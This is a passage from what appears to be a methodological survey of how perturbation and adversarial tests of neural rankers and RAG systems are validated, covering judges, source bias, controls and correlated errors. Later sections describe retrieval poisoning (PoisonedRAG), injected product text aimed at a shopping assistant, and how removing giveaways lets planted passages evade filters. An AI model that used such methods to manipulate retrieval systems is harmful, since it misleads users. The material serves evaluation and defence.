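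Other judges have agreed better with people. *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (2026) compared a judge with two annotators on 150 examples and found kappas of 0.68 and 0.64 for whether the meaning was the same. In *Brittlebench*, the judge found only five failures among 2,400 altered questions. Its ratings of paraphrase quality were identical to people's 83% of the time, but the correlation was only 0.45. High agreement with a low correlation can occur when nearly every paraphrase gets the same high rating, because a judge that missed every bad one would still match people most of the time. Testers should therefore include some paraphrases with known faults and report how many the judge detects.

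For a ranking test, the judge should see the query and the altered passage and assign a relevance label, because a similarity rating doesn't measure whether the passage still answers the query. But the alterations being tested can mislead this judge. In tests by Alaofi and colleagues, copying the query into the passage misled some judges. A judge misled this way would wrongly conclude that the passage had become relevant.

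### People as judges, from synonym swaps to model rewrites

The most thorough human checks come from older work on text classifiers. Morris and colleagues examined two attacks that replace words with supposed synonyms until a classifier changes its answer. One attack turned a film's "surprisingly romantic ride" into a "surprisingly sappy motorbike". Earlier studies had asked people whether the original and altered sentences were similar. Morris and colleagues argue that raters should instead say whether the change preserves the meaning, because two sentences that differ by one word look similar even if that word reverses the meaning.

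People rated whether the two attacks preserved meaning on a scale from 1 to 5, where 4 means "agree", and the averages were 3.28 and 2.70. Morris and colleagues then tightened one attack's filters until people agreed, on average, that the meaning survived. Its success rate fell from 85.0% to 13.9% on one set of film reviews and from 93.2% to 5.3% on Yelp reviews. Much of the classifiers' apparent weakness therefore depended on loose filters, although some of the lost attacks may have been valid, since strict cut-offs also remove faithful rewordings.

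Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, used a better test of whether labels survive. They had 378 people label reviews as positive or negative. Each person saw a mixture of altered and unaltered texts but never two versions of the same one, so seeing the original couldn't influence how they labeled the altered version. Participants gave 71.9% of the altered texts the original label, so the paper concludes that people would put 28.1% in a different class.

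But people also disagreed with the original label on 11.2% of the unaltered texts, so the alterations account for only part of the 28.1%. Suppose a share s of the altered texts truly switched between positive and negative, and people mislabel 11.2% of texts of either kind. Then:

0.888 × (1 − s) + 0.112 × s = 0.719

This gives an s of about 22%. If the attacks instead left some texts so muddled that people could only guess, the share would be about 44%. The study's figures can't distinguish these two cases, but either estimate requires the unaltered texts. Under the two worst attacks, 55% of texts kept their label, compared with 87.5% under the best.

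Language models have made synonym swaps more reliable. In *Generating Valid and Natural Adversarial Examples with Large Language Models*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) asked a model for replacement words that would fit the sentence. Two evaluators agreed with the original label on 89.1% of the altered texts, compared with 90.2% of the unaltered texts and 77 to 78% of the texts altered by two older attacks under the same constraints. The study used only two evaluators and covered only single-word swaps, which give a model less room to lose a fact than a free rewrite does.

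Three audits cover freer rewriting by models. In *What Do Rationales Communicate?* (2026), a model paraphrased the explanations that accompany answers. *UNMASK* (2026) checked small edits to online comments and sentence pairs after another model had accepted the edits. In *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?*, Wu, Ho and colleagues (2026) had four researchers check reworded claims from scientific papers.

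| Audit | Items checked | Share valid |
|---|---|---|
| *What Do Rationales Communicate?* | 50 | 72% (strict) or 86% (lenient) |
| Wu and colleagues | 282 | 81.8% |
| *UNMASK* | 100 | 94% |

The share of invalid paraphrases in the same set of 50 is 28% or 14%, depending on how strict the annotators are. The claims study had a similar difficulty. Its kappa was only 0.25, partly because most rewrites got the same verdict, but also because the annotators disagreed about which ones had changed the meaning. One rewrite turned "46.6%" into "approximately 46.6%", which a scientist might reject but someone searching for the percentage might accept. The share of claims that kept their meaning also depended on the instruction to the model. It was 74.5% when the model polished claims to impress reviewers and 90.0% when it added one decorative word.

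Written rules reduce this kind of disagreement. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) told annotators to accept a paraphrased question only if it kept the key entities, relations and conditions, and the intent that determines the answer. *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026) lists faults that make an altered French text fail, including a changed number, a lost negation and a conflict with the reference answer. Its reviewers checked 210 randomly chosen sets of texts and replaced four. In *Lost in the Request*, two authors checked whether 120 requests had kept their intent and agreed on all of them, although authors who wrote the rules may agree more easily than outsiders.

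When a test set is small enough, people can check all of it and fix the errors. For *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), two researchers split the model-written queries between them, checked every one, and revised 6% to sound more natural. They revised another 8% because the model hadn't obscured the technical terms as the test required.

None of these audits had people grade an altered passage against a query. *REANIMATOR* (2025) comes closest. It extracts passages and tables from the papers in an older test collection, TREC-COVID, and uses language models to label them. Eight computer scientists each graded 125 passages and 125 tables on a four-grade scale. Kappa between them was about 0.35, and the best models agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other. The paper recommends considering a fresh relevance assessment for newly created items instead of assuming that a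 label carries over.

A kappa of 0.35 means that many labels will change even when the passage stays the same. If chance would produce 30% agreement, two people give the same grade only about 55% of the time. A relabelling study of altered passages therefore needs the same control as the study of reviews. Each assessor should see the query with only one version of the passage, and some should see the unaltered version. If new assessors change the grade for 45% of unaltered passages and 55% of altered ones, only the 10-point difference is evidence that the alteration mattered.

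### Bounds on the true failure rate

Once an audit has estimated the share of invalid items, the tester can work out how much those items might have distorted the result. Suppose a ranker fails on a share f of all items, and a share v is invalid. The true failure rate is the rate among the valid items, which make up 1 − v of the total.

The true rate is lowest if the invalid items account for as many of the failures as possible. The failures on valid items are then f − v, or zero if v is larger than f. It is highest if none of the failures are on invalid items, so that all of f falls on the valid ones. Dividing by the share of valid items gives the two bounds:

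lowest = max(0, f − v) / (1 − v)

highest = min(1, f / (1 − v))

For example, a test of 100 items might have 20 failures and 10 invalid items, leaving 90 valid ones. If all 10 invalid items are among the failures, the ranker failed on 10 of 90 valid items, or 11.1%. If none are, it failed on 20 of 90, or 22.2%. The cap at 1 matters only when there are more failures than valid items.

The next table keeps the measured failure rate at 20% and uses the invalid shares from the three audits and the 10% from the example. None of the audits covered ranking tests, so the table only illustrates how such shares would affect one.

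| Invalid items | Lowest true rate | Highest true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | 14.9% | 21.3% |
| 10% | 11.1% | 22.2% |
| 14% | 7.0% | 23.3% |
| 18.2% | 2.2% | 24.4% |
| 28% | 0% | 27.8% |

Under the strict standard from *What Do Rationales Communicate?*, a ranker could have a 20% failure rate even if it never failed on a valid item. The failure rate on valid items could be further below the reported rate than above it, so invalid items are mainly a reason to suspect that the reported rate is too high.

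The kind of test suggests which end of the range is closer to the true failure rate. If a paraphrase has lost the answer, a good ranker lowers the passage's score, and the tester records a failure. The tester also records a failure when an inserted sentence accidentally answers the query and the passage rises. Invalid items in both tests tend to be among the failures, so the true rate is probably near the lower bound. With distractors, the true rate can be nearer the upper bound. If a supposed distractor contains the correct answer, the system will probably answer correctly and pass, which hides some of its weakness.

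A tester can replace the range with an estimate by auditing failures and passes separately. Suppose 30% of the 20 failures in the example and 5% of the 80 passes are invalid. Removing those 6 failures and 4 passes, again 10 invalid items in total, leaves 14 failures among 90 valid items, a failure rate of 15.6%.

An audit that looks mainly at failures can't be used to estimate v for the whole test. *Tampered ML* (2026) tests whether models can recognise a flaw that another model put into a research design. Its human reviewers concentrated on items that the strongest models got wrong, so the paper treats their results as a stress test rather than an estimate for the full set. Using the invalid share from such a sample in the formulas would probably overstate v, because faulty items are likely to be more common among the failures.

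Small audits add their own uncertainty. If 14 of 50 randomly chosen items are invalid, the invalid share of the whole test could plausibly be about 17% to 42%. If the measured failure rate is 20%, the true rate could then be anywhere from 0% to 34%. Finding the same proportion in an audit of 500 items would narrow the invalid share to between 24% and 32%, but the true failure rate could still be zero because invalid items could account for every measured failure. In that case, the tester needs better paraphrases more than a larger audit.

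## Rankers that respond to machine style

A rewrite that preserves a passage's meaning can still mislead a tester, because a language model changes the passage's style along with its wording. Suppose a model is told to rewrite the passage about washing coffee mugs so that it ranks higher for "tablespoon in cup", and the passage climbs from 40th place to 12th. The instruction may have caused the climb, but if the ranker favors the smooth, regular prose that language models tend to write, any rewrite by the model would have raised the passage part of the way. In a paraphrase test, the same preference can hide a failure, because the gain from machine style may cancel the loss from a missing keyword.

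### Two measures of source bias

Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2023) coined the term "source bias" in *Neural Retrievers are Biased Towards LLM-Generated Content*. They had Llama 2 rewrite every document in two collections of human writing, SciFact (5,183 scientific abstracts) and NQ320K (109,739 Wikipedia documents). The prompt was "Please rewrite the following text", and the model never saw the queries, so it couldn't tailor the text to them. Each rewrite kept its original's relevance label. The researchers and some colleagues then compared 50 pairs from each collection without knowing which version was which. The majority judged the two versions equally relevant in all 50 SciFact pairs and 49 of the NQ320K pairs.

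They mixed the rewrites with the originals, ran each ranker on the mixture, and calculated nDCG twice from the same ranked list. The first calculation (H) treats every machine-written document as irrelevant, and the second (M) treats every human-written one as irrelevant. The measure of preference is the relative difference:

relative difference = (H − M) / ((H + M) / 2) × 100%

The relative difference runs from −200% to +200%, and a negative figure means that the ranker favours machine text. On SciFact's 300 test queries, the embedding retriever ANCE put the right human-written abstract first for 46 and the right rewrite first for 74. Counting only first place, H was therefore 15.3 and M was 24.7. The difference of −9.4, divided by the average of 20.0, gives −47.0%. A ranker with no preference would produce a split that uneven only about 1% of the time.

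The relative difference depends heavily on how many places it covers. If a ranker put the rewrite first and the original second for every query, the difference would be −200% for first place alone. Over five places, the rewrite would score 1.00 and the original 0.63, a difference of −45%. ANCE's figure shrinks to −14.2% over five places, so results from two studies are comparable only if they cover the same number of places.

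*Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (Huang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) uses a different measure, the difference in rank-weighted source share. The first five places have the same weights as in nDCG (1.00, 0.63, 0.50, 0.43 and 0.39), which add up to 2.95. The measure is the human-written passages' share of that total minus the machine-written passages' share, so it runs from −1 to +1. If machine text is in first and third place and human text fills the other three, the score is (1.45 − 1.50) / 2.95, or about −0.02. The measure doesn't use relevance labels, so a retriever that returns useless human-written passages still counts as favouring human text.

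### Which rankers favour machine text

The table gives some of Dai and colleagues' relative differences for first place on SciFact, in percent. MiniLM and monoT5 reranked BM25's top 100.

| Ranker | Llama 2 rewrites | ChatGPT rewrites |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | +23.9 | 0.0 |
| ANCE | −47.0 | −31.4 |
| TAS-B | −45.3 | −22.1 |
| Contriever | −25.5 | −31.6 |
| MiniLM | −42.2 | −64.4 |
| monoT5 | −67.3 | −59.4 |

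All the neural rankers favoured machine text, and the rerankers mostly did so more strongly than the retrievers. BM25 either leaned towards human text or showed no preference. One likely reason is that people wrote the queries, and a machine rewrite replaces some of the words the queries would share with human text. Dai and colleagues concluded that neural retrievers in general are biased towards machine text, and suggested that this is because the retrievers are built much like the language models that write it.

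Two studies from 2026 narrow that conclusion. Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, point out that the original study's four embedding retrievers had all been fine-tuned on MS MARCO, so the bias could come from that training instead of the architecture. They therefore tested retrievers before and after fine-tuning on MS MARCO. The "before" versions are unsupervised, which means they learned from raw or automatically paired text, without human relevance labels. The figures are again relative differences for first place, in percent.

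| Retriever | SciFact, before | SciFact, after | NQ320K, before | NQ320K, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | +19.9 | −25.5 | +17.7 | −22.6 |
| E5 | −117.2 | −37.7 | +51.0 | −17.2 |
| AugTriever, TQGen+ version | −11.3 | −75.9 | −95.6 | +7.4 |
| AugTriever, All version | +8.4 | −71.4 | −91.3 | −5.3 |

(The formula printed in their paper omits the division by two, but their figures include it.)

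Before fine-tuning, four of the eight results favoured human text and four favoured machine text. Afterwards, seven favoured machine text. The training replaced very mixed preferences with a fairly uniform one. This describes the results more accurately than Xion and Nejdl's claim that the training consistently shifts rankings towards machine text, because three results moved the other way, all from an extreme preference for machine text.

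The AugTriever rows are also weak evidence. After fine-tuning, the TQGen+ version put a correct SciFact document first for only 29 of the 300 queries, down from 138, so its −75.9% is based on 9 human-written documents and 20 rewrites. Fine-tuning doesn't usually damage a retriever this badly. The Contriever row is better evidence because it uses the standard public version of the fine-tuned model.

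Huang and colleagues compared 13 retrievers on 14 datasets that pair human passages with Llama 2 rewrites. The five retrievers trained mainly on relevance labels each favoured machine text on all 14 datasets. Results varied among the general-purpose embedding models, with GTE favouring machine text on 13 datasets and BCE favouring human text on 12. Among the unsupervised retrievers, SimCSE favoured human text on 13 datasets, and Contriever favoured each kind of text on seven.

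They then fine-tuned the three unsupervised retrievers on MS MARCO themselves. On the MS MARCO test queries, Contriever's difference in source share fell from +0.280 to +0.012, a large shift towards machine text that left it almost neutral on this dataset. SimCSE shifted further, from +0.384 to −0.053. Across all 42 combinations, 34 moved towards machine text and 38 ended below zero. The eight that did not move towards machine text had all started below zero and stayed there. Xion and Nejdl's three exceptions had also started below zero, though one ended above it. Here the fine-tuning clearly worked as search training, since Contriever's nDCG over five places on MS MARCO rose from 0.504 to 0.676.

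Length could have explained some of this, because the rewrites are usually shorter. In FiQA, the set of financial questions, they average 108 words, compared with 133 for the originals. Huang and colleagues had another model lengthen the machine-written passages, without changing their meaning, until they were longer than the human ones. The retrievers trained on relevance labels still favoured machine text, though the size of the preference changed. This makes length an unlikely cause, but the control is imperfect because models that lengthen a passage sometimes add information, as ChatGPT did with the *Bat Out of Hell* passage, and an extra fact can make a passage a better answer.

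Training on relevance labels does not always make a ranker favour machine text. When Xion and Nejdl fine-tuned their retrievers on the human-written NQ320K documents, all four favoured human text on that collection, with Contriever reaching +96.4%. After training on Llama 2's rewrites of the same documents, Contriever scored −49.7%. The training and test queries share one collection, so the retrievers may partly have learned to recognise particular documents. Either way, testers have to measure the preference of the ranker under test, because they can't assume it favours machine text just because it is neural, or even because it learned from relevance labels.

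### The dispute over perplexity

Machine rewrites have lower perplexity than their originals, meaning they are more predictable to a language model. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Perplexity-Trap*, argue that this causes source bias. They had Llama 2 rewrite documents at several temperatures. Lower temperatures gave more predictable text, and ANCE scored that text higher, with correlations stronger than −0.8 on all three datasets.

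This is useful evidence because every version was machine-written, so a general difference between human and machine writing can't explain the result. But the correlations are between averages for each temperature, and averaging removes nearly all the variation among individual documents. A higher temperature can also make the meaning less clear, which would justify a lower score.

Wang and colleagues also estimated the effect with a two-stage regression. The first stage predicts a document's perplexity from its source alone, human or machine. The second stage relates the ranker's scores to those predictions. With only two sources, this amounts to dividing one gap by another:

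effect = (average machine score − average human score) / (average machine perplexity − average human perplexity)

If machine versions scored 0.3 higher and their perplexity was 10 points lower, the estimated effect would be −0.03 per point of perplexity. This calculation assumes that source affects the score only through perplexity. If rankers responded to tidier sentence structure instead, the formula would produce the same number, which would then be mistaken for an effect of perplexity. Even on that assumption, only 10 of the paper's 18 estimates are statistically significant, though all ten are negative.

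Xion and Nejdl tested whether low perplexity raises scores by comparing individual pairs of originals and rewrites. They calculated the perplexity of each text by attaching BERT's word-prediction layer to each retriever's own network. The version with lower perplexity scored higher only about half the time. For Contriever on SciFact, it did so 42.2% of the time before MS MARCO training and 46.1% after. This counts against the perplexity explanation, but the perplexity figures may be poor because fine-tuning had changed the networks while the prediction layer stayed the same.

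Huang and colleagues found correlations of −0.021 to −0.033 between perplexity and score over about 57.6 million query-document pairs, so perplexity accounts for at most about a thousandth of the variation in scores. It could still cause source bias, because most of that variation comes from documents on different subjects. Two versions of the same passage have nearly equal scores, and a small effect can decide which ranks higher. But nobody has separated perplexity from the other features of machine prose, and it may only accompany whatever the rankers respond to.

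### How training could create the preference

Huang and colleagues look for the cause in the training data. Retrievers learn from passages that people marked as relevant and others used as non-answers. In MS MARCO, the marked passages have lower perplexity and slightly more specialised vocabulary than the rest of the collection. Rewrites differ from their originals in the same two ways. A retriever that learns to treat these features as signs of relevance will score rewrites higher for reasons unrelated to the query.

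Valentini, Altszyler and Fajcik show in *Do Neural Retrievers Prefer Certain Documents?* (2026) that retrievers can learn such hints. They put a meaningless marker at the start of 90% of the relevant training documents and 10% of the others. After training on this data, their retrievers were worse at finding relevant documents without the marker, while BM25 was unaffected. They found a similar preference in three existing retrievers, which favoured documents resembling those that people tend to label as relevant. These are typically self-contained summaries of mainstream topics. The preference persisted among documents matched on length and other features. They did not test machine rewrites, but language models often write in this summarising style.

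To test this explanation more directly, Huang and colleagues trained retrievers that differed only in their non-answers. When the non-answers were passages marked as relevant to other queries, they were similar in style to the answers, and the average difference in source share was only −0.023. The difference was −0.097 when each query also had one unmarked passage that was hard to tell from an answer, and −0.109 when all the non-answers were hard passages of this kind. The preference grew as hard passages made up more of the non-answers, which fits the explanation. But a retriever also learns more about relevance from harder non-answers, and the retriever with the weakest preference was also the worst at search. Huang and colleagues call relevance training a plausible contributor and not the sole cause.

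They also found a way to weaken the preference without retraining. Averaged over many pairs, the difference between a rewrite's vector and its original's points in a fairly stable direction, n (scaled to length 1). Removing that direction from a passage's vector v gives:

v′ = v − (v · n) n

Over five datasets, this correction reduced ANCE's average preference from −0.093 to −0.009, but TAS-B's only from −0.150 to −0.098. A tester with access to the vectors could run a perturbation test with and without the correction. If it removes most of an attack's gains, those gains probably came from style.

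### Models that write the answer

Source bias in a ranker may not carry over to the language model that writes an answer from the results. Chen and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 a question with two passages, one written by a person and one paraphrased by the model itself. When both passages contained the same answer, the researchers asked the model which one it had used.

| Model | Questions | Chose its own paraphrase (%) | Chose the first passage (%) |
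|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Natural Questions | 56.8 | 71.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | MS MARCO | 58.7 | 73.6 |
| Llama 2 | Natural Questions | 52.1 | 56.0 |
| Llama 2 | MS MARCO | 40.6 | 54.7 |

GPT-3.5 had a small preference for its own text and a much larger one for whichever passage came first. Llama 2 was close to neutral on one dataset and favoured the human passage on the other. A model may misreport which passage it used. Another test avoids this problem by putting a different answer in each passage and checking which one the model gives. When the human passage was correct and the model's own paraphrase was false, both models used the human passage 67 to 81% of the time.

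Style mattered more when the models only rated passages for how well they answered the question. Llama 2 gave machine versions higher ratings, though GPT-3.5 showed no significant preference, and *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) likewise found no strong bias in an LLM judge. These results need repeating on current models. For now, they suggest that distractor tests that put passages straight into the prompt are less affected by source bias than tests that include the ranking step. Tests that skip the ranking step should vary the order of the passages, as Amiraz and colleagues did.

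Chen and colleagues also let their models choose passages that a model had written from the question and its answer, rather than by paraphrasing a human text. GPT-3.5 chose these 86% of the time on Natural Questions and 75% on MS MARCO. This is partly a preference for relevant content, since such passages address exactly what the user asked.

### Unrelated sentences in generated passages

The same mixture of style and content makes a result from Tamber and Lin harder to interpret. They found that, with an unrelated sentence at the start, passages written by GPT-4o ranked higher than passages from MS MARCO. The table shows the percentage of passages that reached first place or the top five. It compares MS MARCO passages with generated ones of roughly 50 words, the closest in length.

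| Ranker | First place, MS MARCO | First place, generated | Top five, MS MARCO | Top five, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BGE-base | 2.5 | 19.6 | 34.2 | 49.3 |
| E5, supervised | 9.9 | 35.3 | 66.4 | 67.8 |
| E5, unsupervised | 3.5 | 6.4 | 33.2 | 26.0 |
| Arctic | 8.9 | 27.2 | 56.1 | 55.9 |
| MiniLM | 0.4 | 35.5 | 62.5 | 68.5 |
| monoT5-large | 0.0 | 23.7 | 42.1 | 60.2 |
| RankT5 | 7.2 | 46.6 | 74.4 | 81.9 |

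The first-place comparison is uneven because an altered MS MARCO passage had to outrank its own original to come first, whereas a generated passage had no clean copy in the collection. MonoT5-large never ranked an altered MS MARCO passage first, which is what a good ranker should do. Its 23.7% for generated passages doesn't show that it failed to detect the stray sentence, since some of those passages may have been better answers than anything in MS MARCO.

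The top-five figures are fairer because the original fills only one of the five places. In these figures, the advantage of generated passages mostly shrinks, and for the unsupervised E5 it reverses. The clearest remaining gap is for GPT-4o as a judge, which labels each passage separately, without comparing it with the original. It gave the top label to 53.2% of the altered MS MARCO passages and 93.0% of the generated ones.

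But even a fair comparison of this kind would not measure source bias, because GPT-4o wrote each passage to be a perfect answer to the query. Tamber and Lin suggest that coherence and complete context may explain the higher ranks. A tester could isolate the effect of the inserted sentence by scoring each generated passage with and without it and counting how often the version with the sentence scores higher. Isolating the effect of style would require host passages that are neutral rewrites of the MS MARCO ones.

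### The neutral rewrite as a control

A neutral rewrite is one that a model makes without any instruction to raise or lower the rank. It gives an adversarial rewrite something fairer to compete with than the human original. The tester needs three versions of each passage:

1. the original
2. a neutral rewrite, by a model that has not seen the query
3. an adversarial rewrite by the same model, at the same temperature and with the same length limit

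Only one version is in the candidate list at a time, so the three never compete with one another. Suppose the original mug passage ranks 40th, the neutral rewrite 30th and the adversarial rewrite 12th. The attack appears to gain 28 places, but neutral rewriting alone gains 10, so the attack adds 18 beyond that. The next table adds two more invented passages.

| Passage | Original | Neutral | Adversarial | Total gain | Gain beyond neutral |
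|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washing mugs | 40 | 30 | 12 | 28 | 18 |
| Steam trams | 55 | 60 | 35 | 20 | 25 |
| Baking tins | 25 | 12 | 10 | 15 | 2 |
| Average | 40 | 34 | 19 | 21 | 15 |

Neutral rewriting can also lower a passage's rank, as it does for the tram passage. In that case, the attack's effect is larger than its total gain suggests, because it also made up for the drop caused by rewriting. For the baking tins passage, almost any rewrite would have had a similar effect to the attack. A tester should therefore compare the versions passage by passage, using several neutral rewrites of each because a single one may be unusually good or bad. Reporting the ranker's scores also helps, since rising from 12th place to second usually takes a bigger improvement than rising from 40th to 30th.

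Style may not account for all 10 places. A neutral rewrite may happen to use a query word, or may explain something more clearly than the original and so deserve a higher rank. The tester has to check the relevance labels of all three versions before treating the 10 places as bias.

The neutral version also needs as many attempts as the adversarial one. If the adversarial rewrite is the best of 20 and the neutral rewrite is a single attempt, the 18-place difference comes partly from picking the best. If the best of 20 neutral rewrites ranks 18th, only six of those places are due to the instruction to rank higher. For an attack that inserts a sentence, the matching control is to have the same model add a sentence about the passage's own subject without seeing the query.

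EMPRA's comparison of attacks doesn't include neutral rewrites of the passages it tested. GPT-4's rewrites moved 65.0% of the easier passages into MiniLM's top ten, but MiniLM is one of the rerankers that favoured machine text most strongly in Dai and colleagues' tests. We therefore can't tell how much of the 65.0% came from instructing GPT-4 to raise the rank and how much came from MiniLM's preference for machine text.

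Paraphrase tests need a different remedy, because the neutral rewrite is the change being tested. PTEB avoids the problem in its search datasets by paraphrasing only the queries. When the passages have to change, the tester can paraphrase every candidate, so that no human-written passage competes with a machine-written one. For the 43 queries of TREC 2019 with 100 candidates each, this would take about 19 minutes at the speed of PTEB's paraphraser. The results would then show how the ranker performs on machine text only. Dai and colleagues tested the original and rewritten collections separately, and their results suggest that overall accuracy differs little between them. On SciFact, ANCE's nDCG for first place was 38.7 on the originals and 41.0 on the rewrites.

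## What one set of model-written attacks can represent

Even when a test uses a neutral rewrite as a control, its result describes only one language model's attacks on one ranker. People who run search systems usually want to know something broader, such as whether next year's spam will get past their own rankers.

### One writer's habits

Tamber and Lin trained two detectors to recognise passages with inserted text. Both training sets used the same kinds of query and keyword insertion and differed only in the unrelated sentences. These were random sentences from MS MARCO for one detector and model-written hateful sentences from ToxiGen for the other. The table gives the percentage of altered passages that each detector missed.

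| Test collection | Source of inserted sentences | Detector trained on MS MARCO | Detector trained on ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|
| TREC 2019 | MS MARCO | 0.8 | 26.3 |
| TREC 2019 | ToxiGen | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| SciFact | MS MARCO | 0.8 | 12.2 |
| SciFact | ToxiGen | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| TREC-COVID | MS MARCO | 8.9 | 23.7 |
| TREC-COVID | ToxiGen | 12.7 | 5.3 |

On TREC 2019, the detector trained on varied web sentences did almost as well on ToxiGen sentences as the ToxiGen specialist, but the specialist missed a quarter of the web sentences. On SciFact, the specialist missed 11.6% of inserted queries, while the web-trained detector missed 0.3%.

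Tamber and Lin warn that model-written text may contain repetitive patterns, which could explain the gap. But ToxiGen also covers a narrow range of subjects, and the detector trained on it may have learned to look for hostility. It flagged 12.6% of the ordinary passages in FiQA, and Tamber and Lin suggest that users' coarse language may have confused it. So the experiment is good evidence that training on a narrow set prepares a detector badly for a broad one, but weaker evidence that using a single model caused the narrowness. Testing that would require two models to write sentences on the same subjects.

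The share of attack passages that a filter misses can vary widely with subject matter, even when the passages come from the same template. Kumar and Sahaym (2026), in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, studied PoisonedRAG, an attack that plants passages in a collection so that a system gives a wrong answer chosen by the attacker. A filter based on perplexity missed all of the attack's original passages for Natural Questions. Kumar and Sahaym then used the attack's template to generate new passages for other collections, and the same kind of filter missed 6% of the medical ones, 55% of the legal ones and all of the financial ones.

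Using several generators and reserving one for testing is a sensible precaution. Liu and colleagues did a simple version of this, using Qwen3-32B to alter their training queries and GPT-4o to alter their test queries. A ranker trained this way can't score well just by recognising Qwen's phrasing. However, both models followed the same rules for the same three kinds of change, so the two sets may still have a lot in common.

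Adding a second writer also can't make up for a missing kind of attack. When Liu and colleagues left false beliefs about entities out of the training queries, accuracy on test queries with such beliefs fell from 50.2% to 45.4%, even though the ranker had still trained on unrelated sentences and other false claims.

Some patterns in model-written attacks come from the code around the model. PoisonedRAG's program puts the target question in front of every passage after the model has written it, so passages from five different models would all have had the same giveaway. When Kumar and Sahaym deleted only the question, the retriever still returned 93% of the passages, but the share missed by RAGuard, a published filter, rose from 19.1% to 76.3%. A crude detector that mainly looked for the question had caught all the original passages, so catching them doesn't show that a filter is sophisticated.

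They examined 21 published evaluations of defences and confirmed that eight used passages containing the question. Five others used passages with a different giveaway, such as unusual length or repeated text. But not every filter depends on such cues. When they ran the released code of another filter, TrustRAG, on a pool of ten passages per question, it removed 99.6% of the planted passages with the question and 98.0% without it. When it had only the top five passages, leaving out the question reduced the removal rate from 99.0% to 85.0%.

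### When models write, filter and judge

Suppose a model paraphrases the passage about *Bat Out of Hell* and makes the release date vague, and a model from the same family checks the result. If both treat the exact date as unimportant, the faulty paraphrase goes into the test set. A second judge helps less if it tends to make the same mistakes.

For example, if two judges each accept 20% of faulty paraphrases and their errors are independent, both will accept 4%. If their errors have a correlation of r, the share that both accept is:

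0.2 × 0.2 + r × 0.2 × 0.8

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 among the errors of ten LLM judges. With that value, both judges would accept 7.4% of the faulty paraphrases, nearly twice as many. Hossain and colleagues estimate that their ten judges provide about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. The standard formula for n equally correlated judges gives the same figure:

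n / (1 + (n − 1) × r) = 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) = 3.5

A hundred such judges would be equivalent to only 4.6 independent ones. Adding more soon stops helping, so it's better to find judges that make different mistakes.

Finding models that make different errors is difficult. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors are more correlated between models that share a developer or base architecture, so using models from different companies should help. But it also reports higher correlations among more accurate models, so a tester who picks the most accurate model from each company loses some of that benefit. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared LLMs with a different type of judge, a specialised decision model, and found that the LLMs also made nearly all of its confident errors, though disagreement among the human raters may explain some of these.

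In *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants*, Krisztian Balog and two colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that ranking and judging are the same task, because both require predicting how relevant a passage is to a query. If the ranker and the judge make the same mistakes about relevance, the judge will score the ranker's mistakes as correct. A new kind of ranker that makes fewer of these mistakes could get a lower score. Training rankers on labels from LLM judges would make the problem worse.

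To test this, they built an ideal ranking by sorting BM25's top 100 passages by their human labels, and a damaged version with the first and last results swapped. They then computed nDCG over the top ten results for both rankings and for some real rankers, using either human labels or labels from Gemini 1.5 Pro.

| Ranking | 2019, human labels | 2019, Gemini labels | 2020, human labels | 2020, Gemini labels |
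|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal, from human labels | 0.892 | 0.864 | 0.871 | 0.824 |
| Ideal, first and last swapped | 0.803 | 0.836 | 0.764 | 0.776 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.747 | 0.947 | 0.699 | 0.933 |
| RankT5 | 0.731 | 0.916 | 0.696 | 0.899 |
| BM25 | 0.506 | 0.712 | 0.483 | 0.719 |

The ideal ranking scores well above both neural rankers with human labels but below them with Gemini's. The comparison is a little unfair to the neural rankers because the ideal ranking was built from the same human labels used to score it, so it includes any mistakes the assessors made. The experiment therefore can't show whether people or Gemini judged each passage correctly, but it shows that Gemini and the neural rankers agree with each other where they disagree with people. In a perturbation test, a judge like this could count a ranker's error as a correct response.

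*Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges* (2026) similarly found that rerankers used as judges gave the highest ratings to their own rankings, followed by those of rerankers from the same family.

The best evidence against this worry comes from the second half of Balog and colleagues' study. They took 4,000 query-passage pairs, spread evenly over the four relevance grades, and had Gemini 1.5 Flash rewrite the passages using Dai and colleagues' neutral prompt. Gemini 1.5 Pro then judged both versions. If it favored text from its own model family, it should have given the rewrites higher labels, but it gave them slightly lower ones. Putting the rewrites into the ideal ranking changed its nDCG from 0.883 to 0.868 on the 2019 queries and from 0.818 to 0.825 on the 2020 queries, and neither difference was statistically significant.

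This is reassuring about machine style in general, but less so about attacks, because nobody had selected these rewrites for their ability to mislead a model. An average over 4,000 passages can also stay the same even if a few dozen of them lost a fact and both the writer and the judge missed it.

Using different models for different jobs is still worthwhile. *DoGMaTiQ* (2026), which generates questions and answers for grading reports, held up in a test for circular judging when it tied its questions to source documents and used two model families, Claude and Llama. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to estimate which mistakes the judges share. For altered passages, people would need to label those examples without seeing the models' labels.

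### Attacks that have to get through a whole system

Most attacks in earlier tests started with a passage already on the reranker's list. In a real system, the attacker's changes may stop the retriever from finding the passage.

Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can It Reach the Generator?*, tested this by adding text to Amazon product descriptions that was meant to make a shopping assistant recommend a particular product. A retriever finds ten products, a reranker keeps five, and Qwen3-8B recommends three. The researchers attacked the product that the reranker had ranked tenth. They first kept it on the list of ten regardless of the changes, then repeated the search with the altered description. The table shows percentages averaged across BM25 and an embedding retriever.

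| Attack | Still retrieved | Recommended, list fixed | Recommended, whole system |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORE, reasoning version | 94.8 | 49.5 | 53.5 |
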